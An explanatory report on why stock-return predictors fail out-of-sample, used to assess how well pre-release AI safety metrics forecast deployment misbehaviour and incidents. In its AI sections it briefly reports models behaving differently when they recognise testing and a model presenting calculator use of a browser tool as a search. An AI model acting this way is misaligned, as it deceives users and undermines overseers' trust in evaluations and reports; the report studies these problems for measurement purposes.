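# Why stock-return predictors fail on new data, and how to test safety metrics that claim to predict AI incidents

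## What return predictors and AI safety indicators claim

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on short-term government debt over the same period. A return predictor is a variable, known today, that is claimed to forecast that premium, such as dividends relative to share prices or the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Economists have published dozens of them. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) tested the best-known predictors on data not used to fit them, and most did no better than a forecast that repeats the past average. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) added 29 newer variables and found that a small number still predicted the premium.

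Developers and testers of AI systems now make the same kind of claim when they measure something about a model before its release and treat the result as a forecast of what the model will do afterwards. This report compares the two fields because financial economists have spent several decades finding out how such claims go wrong.

### The predictive regression

By Welch and Goyal's figures, the US equity premium averaged 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points. The standard deviation matters more for forecasting than the average. A premium of plus 20% or minus 10% is not unusual, and even with 134 years of data, the average is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way (one standard error, 17.79 divided by the square root of 134).

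To forecast the premium, economists usually fit a straight line:

premium(t) = a + b × predictor(t − 1) + error(t)

The predictor is measured before the premium, so an investor could have known it in time. Least squares estimates a and b by minimizing the sum of squared errors. If the true b is zero, the predictor is useless and the best available forecast is a constant.

The dividend-price ratio is one of the oldest predictors and the easiest to reason about. It is the dividends that companies paid over the past twelve months divided by the current price of their shares. A share price is what buyers will pay today for future dividends. So when prices are low relative to current dividends, buyers either expect dividends to shrink or demand a higher return for holding stocks. (Economists also allow for a bubble, in which the ratio drifts and never returns to its earlier level.) If buyers are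 demanding a higher return, a high ratio should precede a high premium.

In *Presidential Address*, Cochrane (2011) fitted this line to US data for 1947–2009 and got a b of 3.8, meaning that a ratio one percentage point higher went with a premium nearly four points higher over the following year. The R², the share of the premium's variance that the line accounts for, was 9%, which Cochrane called unimpressive. The forecasts still had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which was roughly three-quarters of the average premium and about 30% (the square root of R²) of the standard deviation of returns.

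This overturned a settled view among economists. Cochrane says that in the 1970s most of them would have guessed that high prices relative to dividends meant dividends would grow faster. He split the movement in the ratio into the parts matched by later returns and by later dividend growth. Over fifteen years, the coefficient on returns was 1.01, where 1 means all of the movement, and the coefficient on dividend growth was −0.11. If those estimates are close to right, the premium for holding stocks changes a great deal over time, and theories that treat it as constant are wrong. The forecasts appealed to investors because they could hold more stock when the forecast premium was high and less when it was low. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) argues that even a very small R² can improve a portfolio substantially.

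Return prediction is an old idea. Charles Dow, the journalist who co-founded *The Wall Street Journal*, held in *Scientific Stock Speculation* (published posthumously in 1920) that stock prices adjust in the long run to the return on the investment. Academic economists took return prediction seriously only from the 1980s, when several groups found that valuation ratios such as dividend-price and earnings-price were correlated with later returns. More predictors followed, based on interest rates, on how many shares companies issued, and on how much households consumed relative to their wealth. *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth, and Expected Stock Returns* (Lettau and Ludvigson, 2001), which proposed the consumption measure, stated: "It is now widely accepted that excess returns are predictable" (an excess return is a premium). Welch and Goyal quoted that line as the best summary of the literature's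 tone.

### Scoring a forecast on new data

Cochrane's 9% is an in-sample figure. He measured the fit on the same years he used to choose a and b, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known those values. An out-of-sample test tries to use only the information a forecaster would have had at the time. The tester fits the regression on data up to the end of one year, forecasts the next year's premium, records the error, then adds the new year to the data and fits again. Any later information that enters a forecast, even through how the predictor was constructed, introduces look-ahead bias and spoils the test.

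With a quantity this noisy, the size of an error means little until there is something to compare it with. The usual comparison is the historical-average benchmark, which forecasts that the next premium will equal the average of all earlier ones. This is the same regression with b fixed at zero, so it is the forecast that a person who thought the predictor worthless would make. Campbell and Thompson express the comparison as a single number:

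out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(actual premium − regression forecast)² ÷ Σ(actual premium − historical average)²

Both forecasts for a given year use only data from before that year. The out-of-sample R² is positive when the regression had the smaller squared error and negative when the benchmark did. The ordinary in-sample R² cannot be negative, because least squares minimizes the squared error in the sample, and setting b to zero would already match the average. This guarantee does not extend to years outside the sample used to estimate b.

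Campbell and Thompson's benchmark, the average of past returns, includes returns back to 1871, even where the predictor's own record starts decades later. They kept this advantage for the average because a real investor would have had it too. The measure is still in use. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) applies it to a machine-learning model built from 15 predictors, 14 of them from Welch and Goyal's article, but takes the average over a moving window of past returns instead of the whole history.

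In-sample and out-of-sample figures can differ widely. Suppose share prices climb for five years, so the dividend-price ratio falls by a point each year.

| Year | Dividend-price ratio at end of previous year (%) | Equity premium (%) | Regression forecast (%) | Historical average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | | |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | | |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −8 | 8 |

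Fitting one line to all five years gives premium = −5.6 + 4.2 × ratio. The squared errors around that line add up to 91.6, compared with 268 around the five-year mean of 7. The in-sample R² is therefore 1 − 91.6/268, or 0.66, which would be extremely high for annual stock returns.

Real-time forecasts can begin once three years of data are available. Those three points happen to lie exactly on the line −30 + 10 × ratio. With the ratio at 2, the regression forecast for year 4 is −10, while the historical average is 10. The actual premium is 2, so the regression misses by 12 and the average by 8. Refitting the regression on four years of data gives −14.4 + 6.4 × ratio and a forecast of −8 for year 5, while the historical average is 8. The actual premium is 3, so the regression misses by 11 and the average by 5.

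out-of-sample R² = 1 − (12² + 11²) ÷ (8² + 5²) = 1 − 265/89 ≈ −1.98

The regression's squared error was about three times the benchmark's, even though high ratios went with high premiums over the five years. The investor had to forecast using estimated slopes of 10 and then 6.4, and a line that steep gives an extremely low forecast once the ratio drops below anything in the record. Similarly, valuation ratios were very low in the bull market of the late 1990s, and regressions on them forecast dismal returns, which, as Campbell and Thompson recount, did not arrive until the early 2000s. Out-of-sample figures for real predictors are often much closer to zero than −1.98 (Welch and Goyal report −2.06%, or about −0.02, for the dividend-price ratio over their full sample), but they are calculated the same way.

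### The parallel claim for AI

A company about to release an AI model wants to use its test results to predict how the model will behave once the public is using it. A safety indicator is any score or rate measured on an AI system and offered as a forecast of its later misbehaviour or incidents. A typical indicator is the share of test prompts on which the new model fails. Testers write these prompts or choose them because earlier models handled them badly.

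At least one AI safety study parallels the finance work almost exactly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to turn scores on a test of this kind into forecasts for the company's language model GPT-5.4. For each type of failure, the team used data from earlier GPT-5 models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the test result and the logarithm of the rate later observed in real use, then read the GPT-5.4 forecast off the line. This is the predictive regression with models in place of years. The study covers three earlier releases, so each line is fitted to very few points, much like the invented investor's line at the end of year 3.

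The team's own indicator needs no fitted line. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often an automated grader labelled the reply a failure. They used that rate directly as the forecast, which amounts to fixing a at 0 and b at 1. One of their benchmarks was the previous-rate baseline, the forecast that a new model will misbehave as often as the model before it.

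People in finance rarely disagree about what a predictor should forecast, since anyone can look up the premium afterwards. An AI safety indicator could be meant to forecast at least three different things, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The easiest outcome to collect is a score on another test. A researcher may find that models which do well on one benchmark also do well on a second. This is useful to know, but both scores come from prompts that somebody selected. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why such scores may track real use poorly. The prompts may not cover the range of ways people use a model, testers often choose prompts because they provoke failures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes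 an experiment with language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

A misbehaviour rate is the share of a model's responses in real use that a fixed grading procedure labels as a given kind of failure. The rate depends on the grader, which can be wrong, and is usually small enough that Williams and colleagues quote it per 100,000. Sample size also limits how low a rate can be measured. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages for the company's own experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

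An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Getting from a misbehaviour rate to a number of incidents takes several more steps, which a rough product makes visible:

recorded incidents ≈ exposure × misbehaviour rate × chance that a misbehaviour does or nearly does harm × chance that someone records it

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of conversations. A new model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but handles four times as many conversations will produce twice as many incidents if the other factors stay the same, though they may not. Some misbehaviour almost never becomes an incident. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which is deceptive and counts towards a misbehaviour rate but seems unlikely to injure anyone. Incident recording is also weak,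 and Bengio and colleagues write that the lack of reporting makes it difficult to judge how well current safety practices reduce risk. A safety indicator could therefore forecast the misbehaviour rate accurately but fail to forecast incidents, for example if most of the harm came from failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Four candidate causes of failure

A predictor that looked good in-sample can fail on new data for several reasons. Selection means choosing or publishing the best-looking of many candidates, so part of the chosen predictor's measured strength is luck and will not repeat. Estimation error is the gap between a coefficient estimated from limited data and its true value. It can be large enough to reverse the sign, as Campbell and Thompson note happened in the early 1930s to the estimated slope on the earnings-price ratio. Instability is a change over time in the true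 relation between predictor and outcome. Reaction occurs when people who know about the predictor change their behaviour in a way that alters what it predicts. *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) describes how investors trade on a pattern until it disappears. Similarly, developers may tune a system to a benchmark while the properties that matter in use get worse. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

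A negative out-of-sample R² is compatible with any of these. In the invented series, the true slope may always have been about 4 and only looked like 10 because of three chance points, which would be estimation error. The slope may have been 10 at first and then flattened, which would be instability. Or somebody may have picked the dividend-price ratio out of fifty candidates because its first three years fit so well. The cause affects what to do next, because another twenty years of data would shrink an estimation error but would not restore a relation that had stopped holding.

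## Re-tests of published return predictors in 2008 and 2024

Before Welch and Goyal did their re-test, a reader who wanted to know which return predictors worked had little to go on. Each article used its own years, data frequency and statistical method, and a result from the 1980s could change once somebody added another decade of data. So Welch and Goyal ran every prominent predictor through the same tests, on data up to the end of 2005. (The article went online in 2007 and appeared in the journal's 2008 volume, so economists usually date it to 2008.)

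### One method for every predictor

The predictors included valuation ratios (dividends, earnings or accounting book value relative to share prices), interest rates and the gaps between them, inflation, stock-market volatility, share issuance, and business investment relative to the capital stock. The annual data for the dividend and earnings ratios start in 1872. Other series start later, as late as 1947 for the investment-capital ratio. The US had no risk-free short-term debt before the 1920s, so Welch and Goyal estimated a Treasury-bill rate for 1871–1919 from commercial paper rates in New York.

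For each predictor, they fitted one line to the whole sample to get the in-sample R². For the out-of-sample R², they forecast year by year, starting twenty years after the predictor's data began and using only the data available at each date. Because any start date is somewhat arbitrary, they repeated the exercise with forecasts starting in 1965, and again without any data from before 1927. Both R² measures include a penalty for the number of fitted coefficients, which Campbell and Thompson's formula leaves out. For a single predictor and 65 annual forecasts, the penalty is about 1.6 percentage points, so a predictor exactly as accurate as the historical average scores −1.6%.

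They also needed to know how often a useless predictor would do as well by luck. Welch and Goyal used a bootstrap for this because textbook tables are unreliable when samples are short and predictors such as the dividend-price ratio move very slowly. For most predictors, they generated 10,000 artificial histories in which the premium was a constant plus a random shock, so the predictor had no effect on it. The predictor drifted as persistently as it does in the real data. They drew the shocks at random from the errors of the real regressions, keeping the link between shocks to the premium and shocks to the predictor. They then ran the same test on all 10,000 histories. A real out-of-sample result is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the artificial ones do at least as well.

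Finally, they plotted the benchmark's cumulative squared error minus each predictor's. The line rises in years when the predictor forecast better than the benchmark and falls in years when it forecast worse. Much of their case relies on this year-by-year record, which a single R² for a whole century doesn't show.

### Annual results to 2005

Twelve of the seventeen models with an in-sample fit were not significant in-sample, even at the 10% level. They included the dividend-price and earnings-price ratios, the Treasury-bill rate, inflation, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. All twelve also had a negative out-of-sample R² when forecasts began twenty years into the data.

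The other five were significant in-sample. The table below shows them with the two best-known valuation ratios for comparison. "Last 30 years" means 1976–2005.

| Predictor | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
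| Investment-capital ratio | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net share issuance | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Equity share of new issues | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |
| All variables together | 13.81 | −139.03 | |

The book-to-market ratio's −1.72% over the full period is close to a tie with a constant forecast, since nearly all of it is the penalty for fitted coefficients. The ratio forecast very well up to the early 1970s, then badly for a quarter of a century. Estimation error can't fully explain its −29.31% over the last 30 years, because Welch and Goyal also scored the line fitted to the entire sample on those years, and it got −12.37%. Even a forecaster who knew the full-sample coefficients in advance would have done worse than a constant. It seems more likely that the relation was unstable or never existed.

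Estimation error is a much better explanation for the regression on all the variables together. It had the best in-sample fit in the table, but its out-of-sample squared error was nearly twice the benchmark's. That alone would give an R² of roughly −90%, and the penalty for its many coefficients lowers it to −139.03%. Its data began in 1927, so the first forecasts used a dozen or more coefficients estimated from about twenty annual observations. With so many coefficients, least squares can match past returns closely by fitting chance patterns, which then distort the forecasts.

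Only one predictor, equity's share of the stock and debt that companies issue, had a positive and significant out-of-sample R². This result depended heavily on the 1973–75 recession, which followed the oil shock. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by June 1975. When forecasts began in 1965, the predictor's out-of-sample R² was −1.00%.

Many other predictors also owed much of their performance to the same few years. Those years produced about half of the investment-capital ratio's gain over the benchmark, and more than half of the dividend-price ratio's gain during its best stretch, from 1937 to 1984. Welch and Goyal were unsure how much to discount gains from those years. The good years were consecutive and belonged to one unusual episode, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of scattered successes. But an investor would very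 much want a predictor that works in a crash, and nobody knows how to identify such episodes in advance. Welch and Goyal were more definite that no model had performed well on annual data in the 30 years since.

Critics objected that a test like this has little power, meaning it often misses real relations. Welch and Goyal replied that low power would show up as poor forecasts early on, when there was little data to estimate from. The models they tested instead forecast well early on and badly later.

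### Look-ahead bias in the consumption-wealth ratio

One predictor did far better than anything in the table. Lettau and Ludvigson's consumption measure, which economists call cay, starts from the idea that households who expect high returns spend more out of what they have now. If so, unusually high consumption, relative to wealth and income, should precede a high premium. To say what is unusual, one first has to estimate what is normal:

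cay = consumption − β₁ × wealth − β₂ × income

Lettau and Ludvigson estimated β₁ and β₂ once, from the whole sample. In their out-of-sample test, they re-estimated the forecasting slope over time but kept these two coefficients fixed. The value of cay for 1970 therefore contained information about Americans' spending in the 1990s.

Welch and Goyal reproduced this version on annual data for 1945–2005 and got an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%, slightly above the in-sample figure of 15.72%. They also built a second version that re-estimated β₁ and β₂ at each date from the data available by then, and the out-of-sample R² fell to −4.33%. Over the last 30 years of the data, the first version scored 7.60% and the second scored −12.39%.

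Removing look-ahead bias explains only part of the 21-point drop, because coefficients estimated from twenty years of data are also noisier than coefficients estimated from sixty. But a real investor would have faced that noise too. The full-sample version has legitimate uses. Lettau and Ludvigson had in mind households that already know how their spending relates to their wealth, and an economist testing whether expected returns vary at all can reasonably use every year available. But the full-sample version can't show what an investor could have earned by following cay in real time.

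Look-ahead bias can also arise when a test uses data before their publication date. Lettau and Ludvigson later used consumption, wealth and income as three separate predictors in a monthly variant of the measure. Government statisticians release those figures one to two months after the period they describe. Welch and Goyal calculated how much a moderately risk-averse investor would have gained by trading on the variant, expressed as the extra certain return that would leave the investor equally well off. The gain was 0.061 percentage points a month if the data were available immediately, but a one-month delay turned it into a loss of 0.118 points. Welch and Goyal had already built that delay into their monthly tests of inflation, which also comes out a month late.

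A subtler form of this problem affects all of the 2008 tests, as Welch and Goyal acknowledged. They took their variables from published articles by researchers who had already looked at much of the same data. The coefficients in a 1970 forecast came only from data up to 1970, but the predictor had often been chosen by someone who had seen data from the 1980s. This hindsight favours the predictors, so Welch and Goyal called their analysis conservative.

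### The 2024 re-test

Economists kept proposing predictors after 2008, aware of the earlier failures. Goyal and colleagues took 29 newer variables from 26 articles and re-tested them alongside the original 17, using data extended to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample, even though the test period included the years the original articles had studied. Half of the others performed poorly out-of-sample, leaving at most nine or ten of the 29 that still performed reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

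In the harsher 2021 working-paper version, Goyal and colleagues wrote that most of the variables had lost their in-sample support and that much of the literature seemed obsolete. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) similarly summarises the two re-tests as showing that most models have a negative or barely positive out-of-sample R².

A web table by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, gives individual results. Its data end in 2020, a year before those of the published article, so its figures may not match the published ones exactly. The table also gives each predictor's estimated slope for each half of its sample. If the relation is stable, the two slopes should be similar and have the same sign.

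| Predictor | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R² (%) | Slope, first half | Slope, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals (reported earnings not yet received in cash) | 12.82 | 16.68 | 4.70 | 7.16 |
| Growth in consumer spending | 6.37 | 6.85 | −3.46 | −4.78 |
| Banks' credit standards | 4.52 | 2.61 | −2.20 | −1.24 |
| Investment-capital ratio, quarterly | 3.90 | 2.26 | −2.17 | −0.93 |
| Consumption relative to its trend | 4.30 | −1.17 | −1.84 | −1.57 |
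| Factor drawn from many stocks' valuation ratios | 3.79 | −2.21 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Variance premium in option prices | 0.03 | −8.88 | 1.03 | −0.08 |
| Consumption-wealth ratio (cay), quarterly | 0.17 | −11.57 | 2.64 | −0.54 |
| Equity share of new issues, annual | 3.70 | −15.68 | −8.05 | 2.03 |

The first four rows have a positive and statistically significant out-of-sample R². Accruals have the most impressive results, and they do well again in a second set of annual results further down the same table (9.61% in-sample, 12.49% out-of-sample). Credit standards are doubtful, because their in-sample slope narrowly misses significance at the 10% level, and Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore variables that lack in-sample significance. The predictors in the bottom three rows are unstable, as the slope of each has changed sign.

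The web table lists 54 results because some variables appear more than once. Fifteen have a significant in-sample slope, and seven of those also have a significant positive out-of-sample R². Only nine of the 29 newer variables are significant in-sample in any row. The other 20 fail, which is closer to the working paper's "majority" than to the published "more than one-third". One more year of data seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the criteria probably changed between versions. The broad finding holds under either count, but anyone who quotes a failure rate should say which version it comes from.

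### Verdicts that changed

The investment-capital ratio failed the 2008 re-test but passed the 2024 one. In theory, companies invest more when investors demand low returns, so heavy investment should precede a low equity premium. The ratio's out-of-sample R² was −1.77% on annual data to 2005 and 2.26% on quarterly data to 2020, the latter significant at the 1% level.

The ratio failed the first test more narrowly than the number suggests. Its forecasts from 1967 to 2005 had a slightly smaller squared error than the benchmark's, but the penalty for fitted coefficients turned that small gain into a small loss. Welch and Goyal also tested forecasts of the premium over five years, where the ratio did very well, scoring 33.99% in-sample and 12.99% out-of-sample. At the end of 1997, the regression forecast a premium of about −1% for the next five years, while the historical average implied 31%.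 The actual premium was −23% (all in logarithmic returns). Welch and Goyal called the model promising but hesitated to endorse it. Thirty-nine years contain only about eight separate five-year periods, so a single well-timed crash can greatly affect the result.

By contrast, the equity share of new issues did worse in the later re-test. It was the only predictor with significant out-of-sample success on annual data in 2008, but the later table lists it at −15.68% in one set of annual results and −0.32% in the other. Economists disagreed about this predictor even before the 2008 article came out. Welch and Goyal attributed part of the disagreement to the studies ending in different years (1999, 2002 and 2003), because adding or removing a year or two could change whether the predictor was significant.

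A predictor's out-of-sample R² can change sign depending on when the forecasts start. With data from 1927, the earnings-price ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 3.41% for forecasts starting in 1947 and −3.15% for forecasts starting in 1965. A single out-of-sample R² is therefore weak evidence for or against a predictor. The overall pattern across dozens of predictors is stronger evidence, but the results aren't independent because all the predictors were tested on the same history of returns.

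### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that researchers test K predictors, all of them worthless, at the 5% significance level, and that the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95^K

which is 5% for one predictor, 40% for ten and 91% for 46, the number in the second re-test. The expected number of false findings is 0.05 × K, or 2.3 among 46. If the predictors are correlated with each other, as valuation ratios are, the expected number stays at 2.3 but the false findings tend to arrive together, so the chance of getting none is higher.

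This calculation is valid only if the 46 candidates were chosen before anyone had seen the data. The real 46 are those that were published, and nobody knows how many other variables economists tried and abandoned. In the extreme case, 920 worthless candidates would produce 46 significant ones, and a journal that printed only those would contain no true predictors.

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) describes the two re-tests as perhaps the best evidence of publication bias, and reports that only six of 21 equity-premium predictors were significant at the 5% level. Six is a poor result compared with a literature in which nearly every article reported success, especially since these 21 had already done well on much of the same data. If the 21 had been picked in advance, six successes would be good evidence that some predictors are real. Among 21 worthless predictors, about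 one would be expected to succeed, and if the tests were independent, six or more would succeed about once in two thousand tries.

Selection also inflates the measured strength of predictors that are real. What a researcher measures is

measured strength = true strength + luck

Economists usually express a predictor's strength as a t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, and treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as significant. If 46 unrelated predictors all have the same modest true strength, enough to give a t-statistic of 1 on average, chance will spread their measured t-statistics around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1. The highest of the 46 will typically be about 2.2 above that average, giving a t-statistic of around 3.2. On a new sample of the same length, that predictor's expected t-statistic is 1, because its true strength is unchanged and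 its luck in the first sample doesn't carry over.

A publication threshold has the same effect even when candidates aren't compared with each other. If journals publish a predictor of this strength only when its t-statistic exceeds 1.96, about one in six attempts is published, and the average published t-statistic is about 2.5.

When true strengths differ, the best-looking predictor probably is better than average, and part of its lead will last. If true strength and luck both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances V and L, then the best guess is

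expected true strength = measured strength × V ÷ (V + L)

If the two variances are equal, half of the measured strength should carry over to new data. Annual stock returns are very noisy, which makes L large, so only a small fraction carries over.

Each year, Welch and Goyal compared essentially every combination of their variables and used the one with the smallest accumulated forecast error to make the next forecast, as an investor might. This method had an out-of-sample R² of −22.50%, worse than nearly every single predictor they tested. They also built 90 versions of the dividend and earnings ratios with longer averaging periods. Of the resulting regressions, 27 were significant in-sample, but only five of those also had significant positive out-of-sample results. The ratio that used ten years of earnings had an out-of-sample R² of 2.12% when annual forecasts started in 1902 and −11.45%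 when they started in 1965.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 46 predictors, keeping the chance of any false finding below 5% means testing each at roughly the 0.1% level, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.3. In the web table of Welch and colleagues, only four variables have an in-sample t-statistic that large. Two are survivors, the investment-capital ratio and consumer spending growth (the latter only in the second set of annual results). The other two, the factor drawn from many valuation ratios and consumption relative to its trend, have a negative out-of-sample R². Accruals have the best out-of-sample result of all, but their in-sample t-statistic is only 2.98. The correction and the out-of-sample test therefore screen for somewhat different faults. A strong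 in-sample t-statistic makes luck less likely, but a forecaster with little early data may still estimate the slope badly.

To account for the unknown number of abandoned candidates, Engelberg, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Do Cross-Sectional Predictors Contain Systematic Information?*, listed predictors that researchers could have tried. They started with 140 company characteristics that other studies had used to predict which stocks would do better than others. Economists had already averaged 26 of these across companies and published the averages as predictors of the whole market. Engelberg and colleagues averaged all 140 in two ways, once weighting companies equally and once giving large companies more weight. After dropping series unsuitable for the regressions, they had 253 candidates.

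Of the 253 predictors, 43 were significant at the 10% level when the target was the market's return over the next year, compared with about 25 expected by chance. For returns over the next month, 27 were significant, close to the number expected by chance.

They corrected for the number of tests with Romano and Wolf's procedure, which resamples the data to estimate how well the best of many related but useless predictors would appear to perform, and then compares the tested predictors with that estimate. It is less strict than Bonferroni's method when predictors resemble each other, because 253 overlapping series offer fewer separate chances of a lucky result than 253 unrelated ones. After the correction, two predictors of one-year returns were significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. No predictor of one-month or three-month returns was significant even at the 10% level. No predictor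 remained significant out-of-sample over any period.

Asset turnover, roughly a company's sales divided by its assets, was one of the predictors that failed. Its out-of-sample R² for one-year returns was 17%, higher than any figure in the tables above. After correction for its selection from 253 candidates, it was not significant by any usual standard, although the result would have looked publishable on its own. This doesn't prove that asset turnover is worthless, since a correction strict enough to exclude most lucky predictors will also exclude some real ones.

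Engelberg and colleagues checked whether they had reached this result simply by including variables that no economist would expect to forecast the market, since a variable that predicts which stocks will beat others need not predict the market as a whole. They tested smaller groups of variables separately, including valuation ratios, which should in theory forecast the market because they reflect the returns that investors demand. The evidence for that group was also weak. The valuation ratios did worse than the predictors that researchers had already published, as one would expect if the published ones were partly a selection of lucky results.

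### Machine learning with inputs chosen in hindsight

Machine-learning studies of stock returns usually test their models on data that wasn't used for fitting, but hindsight can still enter through the choice of inputs, which is easy to overlook. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, noticed that many such studies give their models a list of published anomalies, which are company characteristics that past research has linked to high or low returns. One of these is asset growth. Economists published it in the mid-2000s, yet the simulated investors in these studies already use it as a predictor in the 1980s. The models receive only numbers that were available at the time, but the choice of which numbers to use relies on later research.

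Li and colleagues study return differences between stocks, not the equity premium, but they measure this kind of hindsight unusually directly. They built over 18,000 signals by combining items from companies' financial statements in every way their scheme allowed, regardless of which combinations later became famous. An investor could have done the same at the time. Li and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on these signals, then formed a portfolio that bought the stocks with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest. For comparison, they ran the same kind of model on published anomalies.

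The strategy based on the 18,000 signals earned 0.95% a month from 1987 to 2019 when every stock counted equally. Its annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, was 1.02. The strategy earned 3.57% a month with one list of published anomalies and 5.18% with another, which had a Sharpe ratio of 3.68. When large companies counted for more, the strategy based on the 18,000 signals earned 0.40% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.30.

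Hindsight may not account for the entire gap. Published anomalies include information from past share prices, which financial statements lack, and a model might also predict poorly when given 18,000 mostly useless inputs. Li and colleagues partly tested both explanations. When they removed the best-known short-term price pattern from the published lists, returns fell only from 3.57% to 3.04% and from 5.18% to 4.87%. Smaller sets of financial-statement signals did no significantly better than the full set. The researchers who found the published anomalies may also have understood something about companies that a mechanical list of ratios misses, in which case part of the gap is skill. The return an investor could have earned at the time was still positive and statistically significant. After estimated trading costs, it was 0.73% a month with all stocks weighted equally.

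## Theory and simulation: how a real predictor can fail the test

A predictor can have a real relation with stock returns and still do worse than the historical average on new data, if estimation error reduces accuracy by more than the predictor improves it. Economists have used algebra and simulated markets to work out how often this should happen. They disagree about how many of the failures in the re-tests estimation error explains.

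### The lower power of out-of-sample tests

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, showed that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable in large samples, as long as researchers use the correct significance thresholds. They called a test unreliable if it finds predictability where there is none more often than its significance level allows. They questioned the view, held by many economists, that out-of-sample success is stronger evidence than in-sample significance.

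The usual reason to distrust in-sample results is that the researcher may have tried many predictors and reported the best one. Out-of-sample tests can have the same problem, because a researcher can see how a predictor did and try another before publishing. Inoue and Kilian derived thresholds that account for the number of predictors tried, and these make both kinds of test reliable again.

The choice then depends on power. An out-of-sample test scores only the later part of the data. If a real relation produces an average t-statistic of 2.5 on the full sample, an ordinary t-test detects it at the 5% level about 71% of the time. On half the sample, the average t-statistic falls to about 1.8 (2.5 divided by the square root of 2), and the test detects the relation only 42% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because an out-of-sample test doesn't simply discard half the data.

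Inoue and Kilian compared the tests by simulation, using a slow-moving predictor. The in-sample tests had more power than the out-of-sample tests for every strength of relation and every data split they tried. They then simulated a choice between two candidate predictors, one real and one useless, and adjusted the test thresholds to account for that choice. An in-sample test with the sign of the slope specified in advance still had the most power. Without a specified sign, the in-sample test sometimes had less power than an out-of-sample test that refitted the regression each period.

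An in-sample test with enough data will detect a relation that holds for only part of the sample, but an out-of-sample test may miss it. The in-sample test is therefore useful to an economist who wants to know whether returns were ever predictable, but an investor would lose money by trading on a relation that had ended. Inoue and Kilian accepted that out-of-sample tests suit some real-time forecasting problems but objected to their uncritical use elsewhere.

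### A simulated market with predictable returns

In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, Cochrane (2007) asked what Welch and Goyal's test would show if returns were predictable. He simulated many histories in which every movement in the dividend-price ratio came from a change in expected returns, and ran the test on each.

The regression beat the average in only about 20% of the simulated histories. In 32% of them, it did worse than in the real data, and that share rose to 39% when the simulated ratio moved more slowly. The ratio's poor record on new data is therefore unsurprising even if it is a real predictor.

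Cochrane concluded that investors probably can't use dividend-price ratios to time the market, because the coefficients are too hard to estimate from the available data. But he also concluded that the failed forecasts don't show that returns are unpredictable.

They don't show that returns are predictable either. For that, Cochrane relied on dividends. When the dividend-price ratio is high, it must eventually fall back, which requires prices to rise or dividends to fall. In his data for 1927–2004, with all quantities in logarithms, this gives approximately

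slope for returns = 1 − 0.964 × φ + slope for dividend growth

where φ is the ratio's autocorrelation, the fraction of its distance from average that typically remains a year later. Cochrane estimated φ at 0.941. If the slope for returns is zero, the slope for dividend growth must then be about −0.093. He estimated it at +0.008, with a standard error of 0.044.

He then simulated a market in which returns were unpredictable. In about 20% of those histories, the slope for returns was at least as large as the real one, so the return regression alone is weak evidence. In only 1–2% of them was dividend growth as unpredictable as in the real data. This is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how slowly the ratio moves. With φ at 0.99, the probability in a closely related test of long-run returns rises from 1.8% to 7.3%.

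### Welch and Goyal's reply

Welch and Goyal argued that nobody should propose a predictor that fails in-sample, so power should measure how often an out-of-sample test succeeds when the in-sample test has also succeeded. Their critics had calculated power across all simulated histories, including those in which the predictor was not significant in-sample.

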